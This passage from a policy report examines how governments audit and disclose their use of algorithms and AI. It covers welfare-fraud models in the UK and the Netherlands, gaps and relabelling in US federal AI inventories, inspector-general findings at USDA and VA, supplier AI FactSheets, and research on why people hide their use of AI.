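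The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), another watchdog, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, was satisfied and closed its inquiry in August 2026. Its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), explains that DWP had assured the IMA, through classified information, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This is weak reassurance, because Amsterdam's first model did not use nationality either, and it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as others.

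DWP is now extending the approach. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The answer, in the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no outcome figures. A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, while staff made all the decisions.

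### Why such audits are rare

Few outsiders get the three things a full audit needs: the model, the data and a record of whether the flagged people had done anything wrong. The Rotterdam reporters got the model by negotiation and the data by accident, but never got the record of outcomes. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record, omits the model's architecture, its training data and how often the department uses it. The usual reason for withholding such details is that fraudsters could exploit them. This concern is fair for exact inputs and thresholds, but much less so for each group's error rates.

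Privacy law is also an obstacle to audits, but Amsterdam allowed one without releasing anyone's file. Reporters wrote the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned only totals. The reporters had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Even so, other agencies could use the same arrangement.

Some agencies have no audit results to release. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. The systems outsiders have examined are therefore not representative. Amsterdam, which opened its files readily, had taken unusual care, and less careful agencies may have more problems to hide.

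Public auditors can demand access to algorithms without waiting for a scandal. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies against a single framework covering governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT security. Three met all the basic requirements. A fixed framework makes agencies comparable, but it mainly tests whether the right controls are in place, not whom a system wrongly flags. Smart Check would probably have done well on such a test just before its pilot.

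## Whether agencies and suppliers comply, and what disclosure achieves

The Dutch auditors could ask for proof that a control existed, but most other evidence of compliance comes from the agencies themselves, and much of it is American. Under M-25-21, US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices, such as testing and impact assessment, to their high-impact AI or stop using it.

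### Who met the American deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and looked at agencies' published AI inventories.

| Agency | What it told the reporters | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place; anything below standard paused or discontinued | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
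| Veterans Affairs | Complied | Compliance fields filled in for 90 deployed uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Guardrails in place for its one high-impact use | Monitoring still in progress and independent review not completed |
| State | No uses decommissioned | One high-impact pilot retired; no appeal process listed for two other uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Still confirming the status of its uses | One use relabelled as not high-impact; another deployed without all the practices |
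| Energy | No reply | Two deployed Copilot tools relabelled as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply from some | No update |

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces, affects the government-wide results most because it reported 215 of the 445 high-impact AI uses, according to Government Executive (2026). Many of the VA's uses were not yet in operation.

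In mid-April the think tank Brookings reported that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards (Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026)). It apparently worked from files that predate VA's update. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, counted 102 deployed high-impact uses with no answer about potential impacts, which was 45% of the total, and 94 of them were VA's. The total was therefore about 227. If VA's update completed all its entries that stayed in use, and nothing else changed, the share with gaps would fall from 85% to roughly

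(0.85 × 227 − 94) ÷ (227 − 4) ≈ 44%.

One department's paperwork can therefore halve the apparent failure rate. But a completed field shows only that somebody answered the question, not that a test took place or that the tool passed.

Agencies have made little visible use of waivers from the practices. FedScoop described only one example, in which the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had labelled that tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. Agencies may rarely use waivers because changing a tool's label to not high-impact exempts it from the practices with less work.

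### How a change of label removes the duties

An agency decides whether its own use of AI is high-impact, and that label determines which practices it must follow and which questions it must answer. If it reclassifies a use as not high-impact, it no longer has to test the system or offer appeals under M-25-21, and the public no longer sees the entries that would show whether it did.

Das and colleagues followed individual uses through the inventories from 2023 to 2025. Many entries had no lasting identifier, so the researchers matched them by title and description and reviewed uncertain pairs by hand. They traced 272 uses that agencies had put in the riskiest categories in 2024. A year later, agencies classified 228 of these as high-impact under the new rules. They moved 16 to "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", a label that requires a written reason. They moved the other 28 directly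 to "not high-impact", which does not require one, and gave no reason for 18 of those 28.

Some of these changes were probably right, since the definition had changed and officials may have been overcautious the first time. But the reasons they gave seldom help a reader judge whether a change was right. The Justice Department gave the same reason, word for word, for all 32 of its presumed uses, saying the output was not "a principal basis" for a significant decision. It also made two entries for PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

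The Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* The Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 59% of its uses high-impact. One of the health department's 2024 entries described a tool that sorted reports about the safety of children released from government care and recommended which to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and the department judged it not high-impact. The tool may have changed, or only its description may have. Another planned tool would "do the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays, and the department did not presume it to be high-impact.

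Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. It lowered the risk label on an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. It also moved a licence plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to pilot status, which exempts some uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who complained that "the file gets thinner" as soon as the department decides a system is less risky than it had believed. The department did raise the risk label on one tool, used for security screening, and filled in the information about its safeguards.

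This doesn't prove that officials changed labels to avoid work, because an agency that had learned more about a tool could have made the same changes. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, blamed the wording of the test. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she argued that whether an output is a principal basis for a decision "can be really hard to tell", and that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Canada's directive already uses a test close to the one she suggests.

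### What inspectors found inside two departments

Inspectors general, who investigate their own departments independently of management, can ask for the documents behind an inventory. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) covers the Department of Agriculture, which runs the SNAP food benefit. The inspectors picked eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested they were high-impact and asked for the department's assessments. The department had not carried out or documented these assessments as required. It had also missed the April deadline and had no policy on generative AI.

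The department had published an inventory as required, but the inspectors could not verify that its list of 82 operational uses was complete, because the list relied entirely on staff reporting their own uses. They also found that 73 of the 82 had started without the security approval that the department's rules require. The sample of eight was too small and too deliberately chosen to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that an agency can publish an inventory on time without having done the assessments that should support it.

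VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Staff had shared 135 prompts for these tools on an internal app, and the inspectors classed 79 as clinical, mostly for drafting notes or summarising a patient's care. VA had labelled a dedicated note-writing tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact and applied the safeguards. It had not done so for the chat tools, although staff were using them for much the same job. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, an analogy the review calls flawed because the tools write new text.

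A label on a product does not cover uses the product wasn't bought for. Nobody buys Copilot to make clinical decisions, but a doctor can paste a patient's history into it and rely on the summary. An official could do the same with a claimant's file.

The inspectors also searched VA's patient safety reports, which number about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI. That is poor evidence of safety, because VA had no category for AI errors and no way to tell which records a chat tool had helped to write. VA accepted the recommendations, one of them only in principle, and set a target of April 2027 to carry them out.

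The inspectors disclosed in an appendix that they too had used an AI tool, Copilot Chat, to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They said they had checked the output against the source material and took full responsibility for the report. They classified their use as not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. They disclosed more than Deloitte first did, because they named the tool and described the material and the check. But they did not state how many errors they found, and they judged their own use by the same test that had kept VA's chat tools outside the safeguards.

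### Everyday tools and other countries' registers

Much of the analysis that officials produce with AI has no entry of its own in the US federal inventory of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to report every use of off-the-shelf AI, so agencies report these tools individually only where they judge the use high-impact. For the rest, they mark which common tasks they use commercial AI for. Das and colleagues found that 86.7% of reporting agencies said they used it to summarise long reports in 2025, but the form had no questions about the data used or how the output was checked.

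OMB's position is reasonable, because nobody could keep a public register of every Copilot summary. But the inventory doesn't show when one of those summaries supports advice to cut a benefit. A note in the advice itself would be more practical.

Australian agencies publish general statements about their use of AI. In its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, the Department of Finance states that staff use AI to analyse data, summarise information and support policy analysis, but that it does not use AI for "decision making and administrative action". Both claims can be true, because the policy analysis may shape a decision that somebody else makes later. The statement lists no individual uses, gives no results from checks and does not mention AI used by the department's consultants, although Finance wrote the contract terms on that subject. A website that tracks these statements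 marks parts of the text as template language. One department's statement cannot represent all of them, but readers learn little from such standard wording about what any particular agency does.

Britain's transparency records are more specific, since each describes one tool. By January 2025 departments had published only 33, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Without a complete list of the tools in use, nobody can tell what share of them the register covers. A record can also omit a good deal, as the one for DWP's benefit advances model did.

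Earlier research cited by Das and colleagues found that Canada's AI register emphasises what systems can do and how much time they save, and largely leaves out staff training, human judgement and the handling of uncertainty. Canada planned to replace this first version by the end of 2026. Das and colleagues want registers to keep old entries visible and explain every change of label. Otherwise each release overwrites the last, and outsiders have to reconstruct what changed.

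U.S. agencies left fewer required answers blank in their AI inventories in 2025 than in 2024. But on four questions that the researchers compared, the Justice Department accounted for most of the gains and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for most of the losses. VA had described in detail the patient data used in a score that assesses care needs, then left the same question blank a year later. A reader might mistake this change in reporting for a change in the system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 earlier inventories (GAO).

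### What suppliers write about their own AI

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when governments ask suppliers to describe their AI. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mainly American state and local governments, created the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. Suppliers fill it in themselves, and the coalition mostly checks that they have answered every question.

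The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers separately scored the forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), using published criteria, and settled disagreements by discussion. They also grouped the answers by theme.

Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, ten got the middle score and seven got the highest. One supplier wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. On performance, 21 forms contained no results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Other suppliers gave figures that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No supplier reported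 a test on publicly available data.

The interviews help explain why. Many suppliers treated the form as advertising, which made sense because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Suppliers also feared that competitors would obtain their answers through freedom of information requests. Some could not have answered fully because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on.

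Agencies differed in what they wanted from the form. One official was always thinking about training data, while another didn't care how a product worked as long as it solved the problem. Agencies and suppliers both valued the form for starting conversations, and one agency got franker answers once a supplier trusted that the questions were not meant to trap it. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the form to decide what to ask next, and tests or independent audits to judge quality.

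The scores measure how much suppliers disclosed, not whether it was true, so a detailed but false answer would have scored well. The suppliers had chosen to take part, and the researchers worked with the coalition as volunteers, which gave them good access but also a stake in its success. The forms describe AI products rather than consultants' reports. A consultant has an easier task, since it can at least say where it used a chatbot, but it has the same reason to describe the time saved and leave out the error rate.

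### Why people hide their use of AI

Disclosing AI use can reduce trust in the person who discloses it. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report thirteen experiments on how people judge someone who discloses using AI for a task. Across jobs that included analyst, professor and manager, participants trusted those who disclosed less than those who did not. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

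These experiments measured trust, not the quality of the work, so they can't show whether the lower trust was deserved. Some distrust is useful if it leads a buyer to check the work. It does harm if she rejects a careful report because it mentions AI and accepts a careless one that doesn't.

The results also suggest when a purely self-interested supplier would hide its use of AI. If the supplier loses an amount d by disclosing and a larger amount e by being exposed, it will stay silent whenever the chance of exposure is below d/e. If e is twice d, that threshold is 50%. Outsiders have little chance of exposing AI use in a report that never leaves the department, so a duty to disclose needs to be backed by some chance of an audit.

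In a survey by Macabacus, which sells software to finance professionals, 62% of respondents believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of that group, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 87% of respondents used AI at least weekly for financial models and presentations, while only 23% of firms had comprehensive checks.

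The headline overstates what the survey found. Respondents reported what they believed, and nobody examined the documents. Nor can anyone confirm an error that went unnoticed. Randall doesn't give the number of responses, the survey covered finance rather than government consulting, and Macabacus gains if firms worry about checking. The survey is reasonable evidence that many professionals don't trust their own review process, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate for reports on welfare. Staff who use unapproved tools also have a reason not to admit it, so a survey or a self-reported inventory may miss the use that most needs checking.

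### Who can use a disclosure

The buyer can do the most with a disclosure, because it can still ask questions, run tests or withhold payment. But it may not act on the disclosure. DEWR knew about Deloitte's code-analysis tool, and there is no sign that anyone tested it. Buyers also don't always record what they learn. Four large American agencies were not ready to share lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require them to collect any (GAO).

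A decision-maker needs the disclosure attached to the particular finding. If a doctor reads a note without knowing that a chat tool drafted it, she has no special reason to compare it with the patient's account. A general notice that "AI may have been used" is little better, because it lowers trust in every sentence equally, and the Los Angeles caseworkers showed how poorly people judge which AI suggestions to believe. With a note that AI summarised pages 40 to 60 of a transcript, and that nobody has compared the summary with the original, the decision-maker knows what to check.

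The public benefits from disclosure mostly through journalists, researchers and campaigners. They found the conflicting labels on PATTERN and the deleted safeguards at Homeland Security because the inventories, though poor, were public. Such findings can embarrass an agency into improving an entry. Homeland Security has also retired Hurricane Score, which rated from one to five how likely an immigrant was to evade the authorities, but it gave no reason, so the retirement cannot be credited to the inventory.

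The people affected by a decision get the least from a public register. Someone with a Hurricane Score rating of five would have had to know that the tool existed, find its entry and guess that officials had used the tool in her case. Das and colleagues found that the 2024 entry described a process for contesting an outcome, but that according to the 2025 entry the law ruled out an appeal. She needed a notice in her own case with the score, the main reasons for it and a way to correct them, which even a perfect public register would not have provided.

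### Whether disclosure is unfair to suppliers

David Timm, a lawyer who represents government contractors, complains that agencies impose costly disclosure duties on suppliers while hiding their own use of AI to judge bids. By his count, civilian agencies listed more than 50 AI uses related to procurement or administration and labelled only one high-impact (Timm, in *Disclosure for thee but not for me*). He is surely right that a supplier who loses a contract because of a chatbot's mistake deserves to know. But some of the tools on his list only help draft documents, so not everything on it is necessarily high-impact. His evidence supports more disclosure by agencies rather than less by suppliers.

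He was also writing about GSA's June draft clause. The final version usually exempts a contractor's internal tools, so the burden he feared now falls on fewer firms.

The risk to a supplier of disclosing its AI use depends on what the buyer asks. The suppliers in Kuehnert and colleagues' interviews worried about competitors and legal risk, and small firms without lawyers worried most. Those fears are realistic, since Deloitte's letters about its AI tools became public through freedom of information law. But they mostly concern a firm's methods, and a firm can tell a buyer where it used AI without revealing its methods.

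It is less clear whether honest suppliers lose business. The trust experiments suggest that they might, even under a rule that applies to everyone, because the effect also appeared when disclosure was compulsory. Real buyers sometimes react differently. DEWR approved Deloitte's code tool when the firm proposed it, and Timm himself describes an American agency that paid a 15% premium to a bidder who promised to use Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date. But these are only two cases, and in both the supplier presented AI as an advantage before the work began. They don't show how a buyer would react to a consultant who admitted, when delivering a report, that a chatbot had filled in the footnotes.

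A buyer can reduce the penalty for disclosing AI use by asking every bidder the same questions and scoring their plans for checking AI output, instead of marking them down for using it. It also has to examine some work from firms that declare no AI use. If it checks only the reports that mention AI, honest suppliers will face all the scrutiny and the others will have another reason to hide their use of AI.
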